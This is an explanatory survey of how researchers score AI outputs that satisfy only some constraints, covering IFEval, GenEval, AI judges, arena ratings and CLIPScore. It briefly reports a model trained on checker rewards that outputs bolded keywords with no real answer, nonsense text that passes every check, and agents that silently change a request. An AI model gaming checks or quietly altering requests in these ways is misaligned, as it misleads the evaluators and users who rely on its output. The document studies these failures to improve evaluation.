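# Scoring AI outputs that satisfy only some of a request's constraints

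## What it means to satisfy part of a request

Instruction following is an AI system's ability to produce what a user asked for, in the way the user asked for it. Requests routinely carry several requirements on content, length, format or tone, and an output often meets only some of them. Evaluators need a rule for scoring these outputs, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

A constraint is one requirement in a request that an output can meet or fail, such as a length limit, a colour or a forbidden library. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) is a test set for AI models that grade other models' answers. It counts constraints in the user's latest message, along with any directives from earlier in the conversation or from the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that still apply. It excludes background facts and reference texts.

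### The recall notice

Suppose a shop manager asks an AI system for a product recall notice, for a kettle, and sets six constraints:

1. exactly three bullet points
2. under 80 words
3. formal tone
4. the return deadline of 14 May
5. that deadline in bold
6. no mention of the supplier

Two responses are identical except for the last bullet. In Response A it reads "Please return the kettle to any branch for a full refund." In Response B it reads "Please return the kettle to any branch by **15 May** for a full refund." Both notices have three bullets, stay under 80 words, keep a formal tone and leave out the supplier, so the only problem is with the deadline.

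Response A shows an omission: nothing in the notice answers to the deadline constraint. Response B shows a substitution: the notice answers the constraint with something other than what the manager asked for. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, drew much the same line when they had models write business reports containing up to 500 prescribed words. If "accountability" appears nowhere in the report, that is an omission error. If "accountable" turns up in its place, they call it a modification error. (Their distinction has outlasted their scores. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a software vendor's 2026 re-run of the test, found newer models perfect at 500 words.)

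The distinction between modifying a required word and omitting it is harder to apply than it looks. The scoring program that Jaroslawicz and colleagues used recorded a modification when the report contained at least the first 80% of the required word. Under that rule, "strategic" counts as a modification of "strategy". But "accountable" shares only the first nine of the fourteen letters in "accountability", so the rule as written would count it as an omission, even though the paper uses it as an example of modification.

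The wording of a constraint matters as much as thresholds do in classifying a failure. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, describe a request for a car-shaped mailbox, for which the image generator FLUX.2 produced an ordinary mailbox on wheels. The grading model coded this as a missing element. That is right if the constraint is "a car shape", because the image has none. If the constraint is "a mailbox of a certain kind", the generator substituted another kind. Response B has a similar ambiguity. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), a taxonomy of errors in filmed step-by-step procedures, separates substitution, where one step replaces another, from "wrong execution", where the intended step happens with the wrong parameters. A notice that states the wrong deadline could go under either heading, and substitution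 in the broad sense covers both.

### When one constraint hangs on another

The fifth constraint, bold type for the deadline, poses a different problem because Response A contains no deadline to put in bold. This is a dependency, where one constraint has meaning only if another is met. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) built dependencies into the scoring of images. For the request "a blue motorcycle", it treats "there is a motorcycle" as the parent of "the motorcycle is blue", and skips the colour question if the answer to the motorcycle question is no. Otherwise, AI models that answer questions about images would answer "no" when asked whether a picture contained a motorcycle, then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle was blue. The rule for combining verdicts determines whether the skipped question counts as a failure or drops out of the total.

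Response B is harder to score because it puts a deadline in bold, but the deadline isn't 14 May. It passes if the evaluator asks "Is the deadline in bold?" but fails if the question is "Is '14 May' in bold?" Under the guidelines in *IF-RewardBench*, annotators should reject a list of questions that misstates a constraint, for instance by turning an ordered list into an unordered one. Replacing "14 May" with "the deadline" is a smaller error and much easier to miss.

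A third possible verdict is that Response B partly meets the bold-type constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) allows for this verdict. Its annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and used "partial" for the 33 of 653 constraints they judged incompletely satisfied. "No" covers both constraints that a response clearly violates and ones it ignores, so the labels don't distinguish a plain omission from a plain substitution. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) has no middle label, partly because evaluators found it hard to agree on responses that partially met an instruction. If a user asks for ten hotel reviews of one sentence each and one review has two sentences, the verdict on that constraint is "no".

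Image researchers sometimes use finer steps. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) uses an AI model to score a requested object from 1 to 4: 4 if the object has the right attribute, 3 if it mostly does, 2 if the object is there without the attribute, and 1 if there is no object. This scale ranks an object of the wrong colour above a missing one, which assumes that substitution is better than omission. That assumption needs its own argument. Scoring by closeness can also be misleading. The date "15 May" has the right month and is only one day off, but a customer who relies on it will still come on the wrong day.

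Constraints can also be linked by order or priority. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps), includes both kinds of link. When order matters, an agent that reaches the right end state in the wrong order fails. When one constraint has priority, an agent that upholds it passes, even if it violates the less important one. Constraints can also conflict. *VCIFBench* (2026) includes instructions in which each constraint can be satisfied alone but two or three cannot be satisfied together. A system can then satisfy the request only in part, and what matters is whether it says so. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave, distinguishes agents that explain the conflict from agents that silently deliver a feasible variant. The constraints on the recall notice do not conflict, because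 three bullets have ample room for a date. Response B therefore changed the request silently and unnecessarily.

### Which constraints a program can decide

A short program can count bullets and words and detect bold type from the formatting marks. Formal tone needs a judge, either a person or an AI model, to read the notice and decide. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises its benchmark around this difference. One half consists of format constraints, each paired with a program that gives an exact, repeatable result. The other half consists mostly of criteria such as "keep the persona of a tour guide", which an AI judge assesses unless a simple detector is enough.

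A program can only partly check the remaining two constraints on the notice. A search for "14 May" fails on a notice that gives the date as "May 14th", and it succeeds on one that mentions 14 May only as the date the fault was discovered. A search for the supplier's name misses "our manufacturing partner in Leeds". The topic of a constraint is also a poor guide to how an evaluator can check it. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) classes length and keywords as "hard" constraints and method, style and structure as "soft" ones, yet a program can easily check a structural constraint such as "exactly three bullet points". Lee and colleagues sorted constraints by the kind of judgment needed to verify them, and about a tenth of theirs needed more than one kind.

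A scorer can't check every constraint by looking at the output. For example, developers tell coding agents to reproduce a bug before fixing it, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent did. Zhu and colleagues therefore check the record of the agent's actions along with the code.

### What the request leaves unsaid

The manager did not write that the notice must name the right product or must not include a made-up injury, because nobody would think to. A notice that failed either requirement would be useless even if it met all six constraints.

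Evaluators face a dilemma over whether to score requirements that a request leaves unstated. *IF-RewardBench* treats any item on a list of questions that does not come from the request or its context as a fabrication. This is a sensible guard against judges who make up their own standards, but it also excludes a question about the invented injury. Abdoli and colleagues, by contrast, deduct points for faults that no prompt mentions, such as fused limbs, impossible shadows and objects that nobody asked for.

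A preference specific to the user is even harder, because it can't be inferred from a general standard. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents given a vaguely worded constraint with agents not given the constraint at all. Without the constraint, agents completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks, but compliance with the full set of requirements was 41.9 points lower. Every run they completed broke the missing constraint. It seems odd to say these agents failed to follow the request as written, but the result still did not meet the user's needs.

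### The same failures in code and images

If a request asks for a function that passes a set of tests without using a particular library, a solution that imports the library can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the person who asked. *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark of code requests, includes a similar constraint that forbids built-in sorting functions. *MultiVerse* (2026) adds behavioural instructions to tasks that a reference model could solve without them. In that benchmark, 30.6% of agents' failed attempts passed every check on the result but broke an instruction.

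*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image prompt for "a brown dog and a black cat". A picture without a cat is missing both an object and its colour. A picture of a black dog and a brown cat has both animals and both colours but pairs them wrongly, so an evaluator who checks only for "dog, cat, brown, black" will find no fault. *Draw and Tell* (2026) counts missing objects and wrong colours separately. In comparisons where an automatic scorer accepted only one of two images, the rejected images from one control model included 16 with a missing object and 31 with a wrong colour. In 17 of those 31, the wrong colour was the one meant for the other object.

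### Two ways of counting, and four uses for a score

Two figures recur throughout this literature. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that outputs satisfy, and the task-level pass rate is the share of requests for which the output satisfies every constraint. If every request had ten constraints and a system missed exactly one each time, its constraint-level rate would be 90% and its task-level rate would be zero.

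In published tests, the gap between scores for individual items and scores for whole tasks is also wide. On the half of their benchmark that relies mainly on AI judges, Xu and colleagues found that models satisfied 90.6% of individual items, but individual models passed only between 53.0% and 76.5% of tasks. Tasks averaged 6.8 items, and missing one fails the task. In the image tests by Kamath and colleagues, human annotators judged that the best model got 85.3% of the separate elements right, but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The strongest coding agent that Zhu and colleagues tested met 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every item on only 19.0% of tasks.

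The right figure to use depends on what the score is for. Someone comparing models needs the ranking to be right and can tolerate considerable error in the underlying scores. Xu and colleagues had three AI judges grade the same responses. The choice of judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, but the three rankings were nearly identical. On individual items, the judges agreed only moderately after correction for chance. Such a judge is good enough for ranking models but much less useful to the shop manager, who needs to know whether a single notice can go out.

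A developer looking for faults needs the separate verdicts more than any total. Abdoli and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Pro Image at 84.8 out of 100 and Ideogram 3.0 at 65.7, but an engineer learns more from knowing that Gemini lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted shapes, while Ideogram often left out requested elements. Training is the most demanding use because the score becomes a reward and the system changes in ways that increase it, including ways the score's designers did not foresee.

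There are three competing ways to produce the score. Per-constraint checking tests each stated constraint separately with a fixed procedure, such as a short program, a unit test or an object detector. Holistic judgment gives the whole output a single score or picks the better of two outputs. Decomposed verification breaks the request into a checklist of yes/no questions (many papers call it a rubric), has a judge answer each one, and combines the answers. Benchmark designers often mix these methods. Xu and colleagues, for example, use programs to check the constraints that a program can decide, and have an AI judge answer yes/no questions about the rest.

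## The case for checking each constraint with a program

Supporters of checking each constraint with a program point to problems with the alternatives. Human graders are slow and expensive, and two of them can read the same answer differently. An AI judge is cheaper, but the score depends on which judge is used. A program that counts words gives the same result on the same text every time, anyone can rerun it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduced IFEval, the benchmark that later work of this kind builds on. They noted that there is no clear standard for an instruction like "write with a funny tone", and they used only constraints that a short program can verify.

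### How IFEval scores a response

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, each with its own checker. Some set the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points. Others require highlighted passages, ban commas, or specify words that must or must not appear. Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts by attaching one to three random constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the remaining prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by knowing one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

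Five of the six constraints on the recall notice have a rough counterpart among the 25 types. This is how the two responses would fare:

| Constraint on the notice | Closest IFEval check | Response A (no date) | Response B (15 May, in bold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | Number of bullets | Pass | Pass |
| Under 80 words | Number of words | Pass | Pass |
| Return deadline of 14 May | Required keyword "14 May" | Fail | Fail |
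| Deadline in bold | At least one highlighted passage | Fail | Pass |
| No mention of the supplier | Forbidden word | Pass | Pass |
| Formal tone | None | – | – |

Response B scores four out of five and Response A scores three. B gets the extra point for putting the wrong date in bold, because any highlighted text passes the highlighting check.

Simple text matching also fails some responses that a person would accept. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last five words in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score uses only the original response. The loose score also uses versions with the bold and italic marks removed, the first line removed (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line removed (often "Hope it helps."), or any combination of these edits. This gives eight versions, including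 the original, and the response passes a constraint if any version satisfies it.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the loose score counts some failures as passes. This could happen with the recall notice in Response B, whose last bullet has 14 words. If the whole notice ran to 90 words, it would break the limit, but it would pass the loose length check because deleting the last line would bring it down to 76. The loose rule treats each constraint separately, so the notice could also pass the three-bullet check with that line still in place, even though no single version would satisfy both constraints.

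IFEval calls its task-level pass rate "prompt-level accuracy" and its constraint-level pass rate "instruction-level accuracy". In late 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring. Loose matching added about two percentage points to each score. By 2025, GPT-5 fully satisfied 95.9% of prompts, and Xu and colleagues now describe frontier models as near perfect on the test, so it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

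### New constraints and a grammar for writing them

A near-perfect score on IFEval could mean that models have learned to follow precise instructions, or only that they have learned its 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench to find out which (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). It attaches 58 new types of constraint, each with a checker, to requests that people had sent to a real chatbot. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires an exact quantity of numbers. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The team concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints and little else.

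The gap alone doesn't prove that, because the team also chose the new constraints to be challenging. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect better. The team trained a model on IFEval's own constraint types but with different numbers in them, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. That model consistently scored lower than one trained on the same range as the test, even though only the numbers differed.

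IFBench's constraints are still hard for models in conversation. Xu and colleagues spread up to three of them over several turns, and the best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint on 48.4% of tasks. That figure isn't comparable with the 2025 scores, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

Both benchmarks need a new program for each new type of constraint. *LexInstructEval* (2025), from the carmaker Li Auto and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, replaces the separate programs with a small grammar for writing rules. Each rule has three parts: a procedure that locates a piece of text, a relation, and a value. A rule requiring the date in the last bullet of the recall notice would have the procedure "take the last bullet", the relation "contains" and the value "14 May". A rule requiring three bullets would have a procedure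 that counts the bullets, the relation "equals" and the value 3. Procedures can be nested, so a rule can pick out the second word of the last sentence of every paragraph. A rule that covers every paragraph fails if any paragraph breaks it.

The grammar also blocks rules that make no sense. Relations such as "greater than" apply only to counts, and those such as "starts with" apply only to text, so nobody can write a rule that checks whether a sentence is greater than five. The researchers compared the engine's verdicts with those of human experts on 500 cases and found 97% agreement.

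The benchmark has 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 2025 models tested, passed 70.2% of them under strict scoring and 49.8% of those classed as hard. Claude Opus 4 passed 37.0% overall. For the two models that *LexInstructEval* examines closely, nesting a rule more deeply usually lowered scores more than adding another simple rule. A report that a model "follows 90% of constraints" therefore means little unless readers know how complicated the constraints were.

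### Checking pictures with an object detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) applies its rules to the output of an object detector, a model trained to find and outline things in images, because a program can't search a picture for the word "dog". Its 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog", are built from templates and cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours, relative positions, and two objects with a different colour each.

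The check proceeds in steps:

1. The detector lists the objects in the picture, with a box and an outline for each. If a requested object isn't on the list, the picture fails.
2. For a count, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number in the prompt. It counts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, against 0.3 elsewhere, because the detector tends to report too many doubtful objects when several of the same kind appear together.
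3. For a position, it compares the centres of the two boxes. One object is "left of" another only if the centres are far enough apart relative to the size of the boxes.
4. For a colour, it crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey, and passes the result to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP picks the best fit from a fixed list of colours.

A picture passes only if every element is right. When it fails, the program reports the reason, such as a missing object or a wrong colour. Unlike a single similarity score, this lets a developer tell an omission from a substitution.

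To test the method, Ghosh and colleagues had five people annotate each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, which rates the overall similarity of a picture and its prompt, agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, even after the researchers had tuned its pass mark for each kind of prompt. It was slightly better than GenEval on single objects and single colours but 22 points worse on counting. The detector had known weaknesses from the start. Objects with holes caused errors in the colour check, overlapping objects of one kind could merge into a single box, and clip art differed too much from the photographs in the training data.

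### Passing every check with nonsense

Surge AI (2025), which helped Meta build a competing benchmark, criticizes an IFEval prompt that asks for a research proposal on how language evolves. The proposal must have at least 250 words, no commas and no letter "c". Surge offers a silly 16-word sentence about people talking differently and birds migrating. Repeated sixteen times, it comes to 256 words and passes all three checks.

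Surge has a commercial interest, but real outputs support the complaint. Pyatkin and colleagues show a response to a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The prompt also asked for certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted passages. The response just repeats the keywords in bold and contains no mathematics. The model was trained with the checkers as its reward, so this is an extreme case, but the checkers accept the same text from any source.

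Wrong answers can also pass, and they are harder to notice. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the program checks only the length, so a response with the wrong man, city and year would also have passed.

One reply is that a checker only has to test what it claims to test. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, admit that neither IFEval nor their own extension of it assesses the task itself. They defend this by arguing that nobody can follow a whole prompt correctly without meeting its constraints. This is a good defence of failing verdicts, since a recall notice with four bullets instead of the required three breaks that constraint however well it is written. It is a much weaker defence of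 passing verdicts, which show only that the response avoided the faults the program looked for. A second measurement is needed before anyone can call high-scoring responses good.

That second measurement can conflict with the first. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model will struggle to write a usable recipe while obeying that rule. The team had GPT-4.1 grade responses from four existing models. The correlation between these grades and accuracy on the constraints varied considerably across the models, and was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. However, GPT-4.1 graded each response against the request with the constraint removed, so it could mark a response down for awkwardness that the constraint had made unavoidable.

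### Constraints that no code can express

Surge AI goes too far when it also claims that there is "almost no overlap" between the instructions people give and those a program can verify. Programs can check most of the recall notice's constraints at least roughly, and Pyatkin and colleagues took some of their constraints from what users said they had tried with models. But they kept only constraints that were easy to pair with a Python function, and they concede that the resulting constraints can seem contrived and that many constraints in real use have no such function. Surge's example of a constraint that a program can't verify is "Maintain a professional tone", and the notice's formal tone is another.

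A less obvious drawback is that the request often has to be written to fit the checker. IFEval tells the model to separate paragraphs with a line of three asterisks so that the program can count the dividers, and to put the title inside double angle brackets so that the program can find it. A shop manager wouldn't write either instruction. When a manager asks only for "three short paragraphs", somebody has to decide what counts as a paragraph, and the program applies that decision every time, even if it isn't what the manager meant.

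Defenders of program-based checks can accept these objections and still prefer programs for the constraints that programs can check. Being certain about four of five constraints is more useful than having doubtful verdicts on all five, provided that the evaluator reports the fifth as unchecked. A score is misleading if it leaves out the fifth constraint and is presented as a measure of instruction following in general.

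### Small changes to the prompt

Even when code can check a constraint, testing a model on one prompt may overstate how reliably it follows that constraint. To build IFEval++, Dong and colleagues turned each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a family of ten: the original, three rewordings, three versions with an extra harmless constraint, and three with a changed number or task. For example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a family only if it passes all ten prompts.

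GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% of families, the smallest relative drop among the leading models. The largest, 61.8%, was for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. The ranking also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++. Most models handled pure rewording well, while extra constraints and changed details caused more of the failures.

The score falls partly because the model has to pass all ten prompts instead of one. If a model passed each prompt with a probability of 95.9% and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain families. The drop to 78.4% is useful because it shows how often a user who asks for ten similar things will get at least one failure, but it doesn't show that a typical variant is much harder for GPT-5 than the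 original.

The finding also counts less against programs than against relying on one prompt, since an AI judge reading the same single response would miss the problem too. Checking with programs made the experiment practical, because ten versions of 541 prompts for 46 models come to nearly 250,000 responses, far more than people could grade. However, when Dong and colleagues used an AI model to look for errors in the original IFEval prompts, many of the prompts it flagged were indeed flawed or ambiguous, and an exact checker can't fix a badly written prompt.

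### Constraints that get in the way of the task

A checker may overlook bad answers, but *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* also raises the possibility that the constraints themselves cause them. The researchers collected maths, question-answering and coding tasks that a model had solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. They added these to the task and ran the same model again. Since the model's original answer had already met all five, adding them should not have hurt its performance.

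Adding the constraints made models fail some tasks they had solved without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of these tasks again, averaged over the three areas, while many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 64.9% and 82.3%. GPT-4.1 mini solved 94.3% of its maths tasks again but only 50.8% of its coding tasks. A separate maths test required between 1 and 16 keywords. Eight models satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems, a loss that a score counting only keywords would have missed.

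A model that solved a problem once may fail the second time for reasons other than the constraints. To control for this, the researchers rewrote maths problems to be as long as the versions with constraints, without adding any. Six models solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of these problems again, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with constraints. On maths, the constraints therefore account for a loss of roughly three to eight points per model, and a good part of the remaining loss appears with any longer wording. The control doesn't cover coding, where the losses were largest.

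The researchers read 50 failures and found two main kinds. In some, the reasoning was wrong. In others, the model had the right core solution but left out something the task required, such as a unit or an edge case. For tasks like these, the obvious remedy is to have a program check the final answer as well as the keywords. The recall notice has no answer key, so a similar failure on anything the manager left unstated would go unnoticed.

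### When the checker goes out of date

A word counter written in 2023 still counts words correctly, but GenEval depends on a detector that was trained on a particular collection of photographs, and the images it scores have changed. Kamath and colleagues measured the effect by having people judge GenEval images from eight generators released over several years. Three annotators judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

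For the two oldest generators, GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score. For newer ones, the gap grew:

| Image generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

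The error is large enough to change the ranking. GenEval ranked Gemini behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel, while the human annotators ranked it first. Papers on image generators often report improvements of two or three points on this benchmark, but Gemini's score was off by 17.7 points. With more detailed versions of the prompts, Gemini reached 96.7% by human judgment, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

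Kamath and colleagues illustrate the cause with a dining table. In the detector's training photographs, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. A newer generator may draw a good table from another angle, and the detector fails to detect it. The program is still consistent, so everyone who reruns it gets the same wrong result.

In *EPIC*, a later paper on a system that checks and corrects generated images, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of the system's pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (83.7%), including all 16 rejected pictures of two objects and 35 of the 41 that GenEval had failed on counting. It accepted fewer of the colour failures, 29 out of 41. The rejections it overturned included a blue carrot that the detector hadn't recognised as a carrot and a red apple that the colour check had classified as pink.

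On its own, this audit would be weak evidence. The second judge is an AI model that may be lenient, and it did not check for bad pictures among those GenEval had passed. Mun and colleagues also had a motive to doubt the benchmark, since two rival methods had beaten their system on it. They note that 83.7% is not GenEval's overall rate of wrongly failing good pictures. But the result is consistent with the human study, which covered both passes and failures.

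Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval in separate parts so that others could swap in better detectors as they appeared. However, each swap would change the scores of every generator, and old results would not be comparable with new ones until somebody reran them. Keeping the old detector preserves comparability, but its errors grow as generators improve. Checkers that count words or match text avoid this choice because they do not rely on a trained model.

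## The case for judging the output as a whole

The shop manager has to decide whether to send the recall notice, and that decision depends on the whole notice. Suppose one draft is perfect except that it runs to 82 words, over the word limit, and another is perfect except for a wrong date. Each breaks one constraint, so a simple count scores them equally, but the manager would readily send the first. A holistic judge can likewise treat the wrong date as far more serious, even though nobody set weights in advance.

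The meaning of a request can also depend on how its parts fit together. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". They ran it through Cho and colleagues' question-writing method and got questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". A picture with the two moods swapped would pass both. A judge who compares the whole picture with the whole prompt could notice the swap.

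Requests also have requirements that nobody writes down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and left some of them out of the prompts. Models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and they were more likely to get worse at these than at stated ones after an update. Stating every requirement in the prompt also lowered performance, because models struggled with the long instructions. An evaluator could keep a private list instead, but would have to anticipate everything that might go wrong. A judge reading the notice can object to a made-up injury without having predicted it. The same judge would reject Surge AI's sentence about migrating birds, which passed three out of three checks.

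### Asking an AI judge

The simplest way to automate holistic judgment is to ask an AI model for a grade. *MINOS* (2025) presents a model for evaluating images and text. Under its instructions, the judge writes a short analysis of a generated image and then gives a rating from 1 to 5. For answers to questions about a picture, the judge assesses "overall quality", considering helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and decides how much each of these counts.

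The alternative is to show the judge two outputs and ask which is better. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash compare images from different generators. Its instructions covered faithfulness to the prompt, text rendering and overall quality, but it returned a single preference. Because an AI judge can favour whichever image comes first, they ran each comparison in both orders. They also collected 1,899 human votes comparing their own system with six others. People and the AI judge favoured the same system in all six comparisons. This is good evidence that the judge can rank systems, but it could still disagree with people about many individual pairs of images.

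### How an arena turns votes into ratings

Public arenas collect such comparisons from people. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

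The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, converts these votes into ratings. It gives each system one number. If system A has rating *a* and system B has rating *b*, the probability that A wins a vote is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal ratings give each system a one-half probability of winning, and a lead of one unit raises it to about 73%. A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. These ratings can be used to compare systems that have never been compared directly. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, the model multiplies the odds (3 to 1 each time) and predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten.

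*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that leaderboards usually scale scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 for the higher-rated system. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the result can be trusted only if the comparisons are an unbiased sample and a chain of match-ups connects every system to every other.

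Even when those conditions hold, the ratings are only relative. Someone shown two recall notices with the wrong date can still prefer one, and the model that wrote it gains points. A "both are bad" vote could record this failure, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* discards those votes before computing ratings.

### Measuring the match between a picture and a prompt

CLIPScore needs no votes or written verdicts. It relies on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. One part of CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a text. Training pushed the embeddings of matching pairs to point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs to point apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, measure the match by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

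CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1, because the observed cosines ran from roughly 0 to 0.4.

Hessel and colleagues designed the score to judge captions of existing photographs. It agreed with human ratings better than older metrics that compare a caption with several written by people. Given a true caption and a copy with one noun changed, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it also scored the true one higher 87.2% of the time. Researchers later adopted it for the reverse task of judging whether a generated image matches its prompt.

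Lin and colleagues' VQAScore uses a model that can answer questions about images. For the prompt "The moon is over the cow", the model is asked whether the figure shows exactly that and has to reply yes or no. Before such a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. VQAScore is the probability of "Yes", so a yes/no question gives a graded score. The model processes the picture and the sentence together, whereas CLIP reduces each to an embedding separately and compares them only at the end. *DEPICT*, a metric from October 2026, still uses VQAScore's question for the holistic part of its score.

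VQAScore agrees with human ratings much more closely than CLIPScore does. *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compared both metrics with human ratings of 800 images from older generators. CLIPScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.28, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. VQAScore's correlation was 0.71 with the model that Lin and colleagues had trained for it and 0.75 with the newer Qwen3-VL-32B.

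That average combines very different results for different kinds of constraint. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on 2,400 images, again from older generators. VQAScore had the highest correlation with human scores on complex prompts, at 0.64. But its correlation was 0.70 for textures and only 0.34 for positions in depth, such as one object behind another. CLIPScore was not among the top two metrics for any kind of prompt.

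### One number for many failures

If a judge gives the recall notice 3 out of 5, the manager still has to find the fault. A written analysis may help, but if it doesn't mention the deadline, the manager can't tell whether the date is right or the judge never checked it.

With long requests, a single score can also stop distinguishing near misses from complete failures. Chen and colleagues had an AI model lengthen prompts over five rounds, each adding an object, an attribute or a spatial relation. The average prompt grew from 16 to 47 words, and the mean VQAScore of eight image generators fell from 0.40 to 0.04. Part of that fall reflects real errors, since the generators had more to get wrong. But the correct answer to "Does this figure show all of this?" is "no" whether the picture has one mistake or twenty. In two examples from Ban and colleagues, the strongest system they tested failed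 between 10 and 17 of about 70 constraints, and an accurate yes/no judge would give those pictures the same "no" as blank ones.

Scores can also bunch at the top. Kasaei and colleagues found that scores from VQAScore and similar metrics were often close to 1, which made it hard to tell good images from better ones.

### The dog and the cat

An embedding can record that a caption mentions a dog, a cat and a chase without recording which animal is chasing the other. *Winoground* (2022) tests for this weakness with 400 examples. Each has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model passes an example only if it picks the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Random scoring would pass 16.7% of examples, and people pass 85.5%.

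Lin and colleagues found that CLIPScore passed 7.8% of examples, which is worse than chance. CLIP chose the right caption for both pictures in 27.8% of examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the right picture for both captions in only 11.5%. This suggests that the two captions have nearly the same embedding. The picture closer to one caption would then usually be closer to the other as well, so CLIP would pick it for both.

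Newer embedding models have the same problem. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), SigLIP 2 scored 10.75% and a larger version scored 13.25%. Models that process the picture and the text together do far better. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report 69.75% for GPT-4.1. They used that model because the scores require answer probabilities, which were not available from GPT-5, so the figure probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The same requirement limits VQAScore in practice, since it works only with models whose developers expose those probabilities.

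*Test-Time Matching* also reports 91.38% for GPT-4.1, above the human figure, under a looser rule. A model passes if the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two incorrect ones, so a general bias towards one picture cancels out. Chance is 50% under this rule, and an older SigLIP model scores 67%, up from 10.25% under the stricter rule. Its embeddings evidently carry some information about word order. But an evaluator scoring one image against one prompt has no second pair to cancel the bias, so the stricter rule is a better guide to how these scores work in practice.

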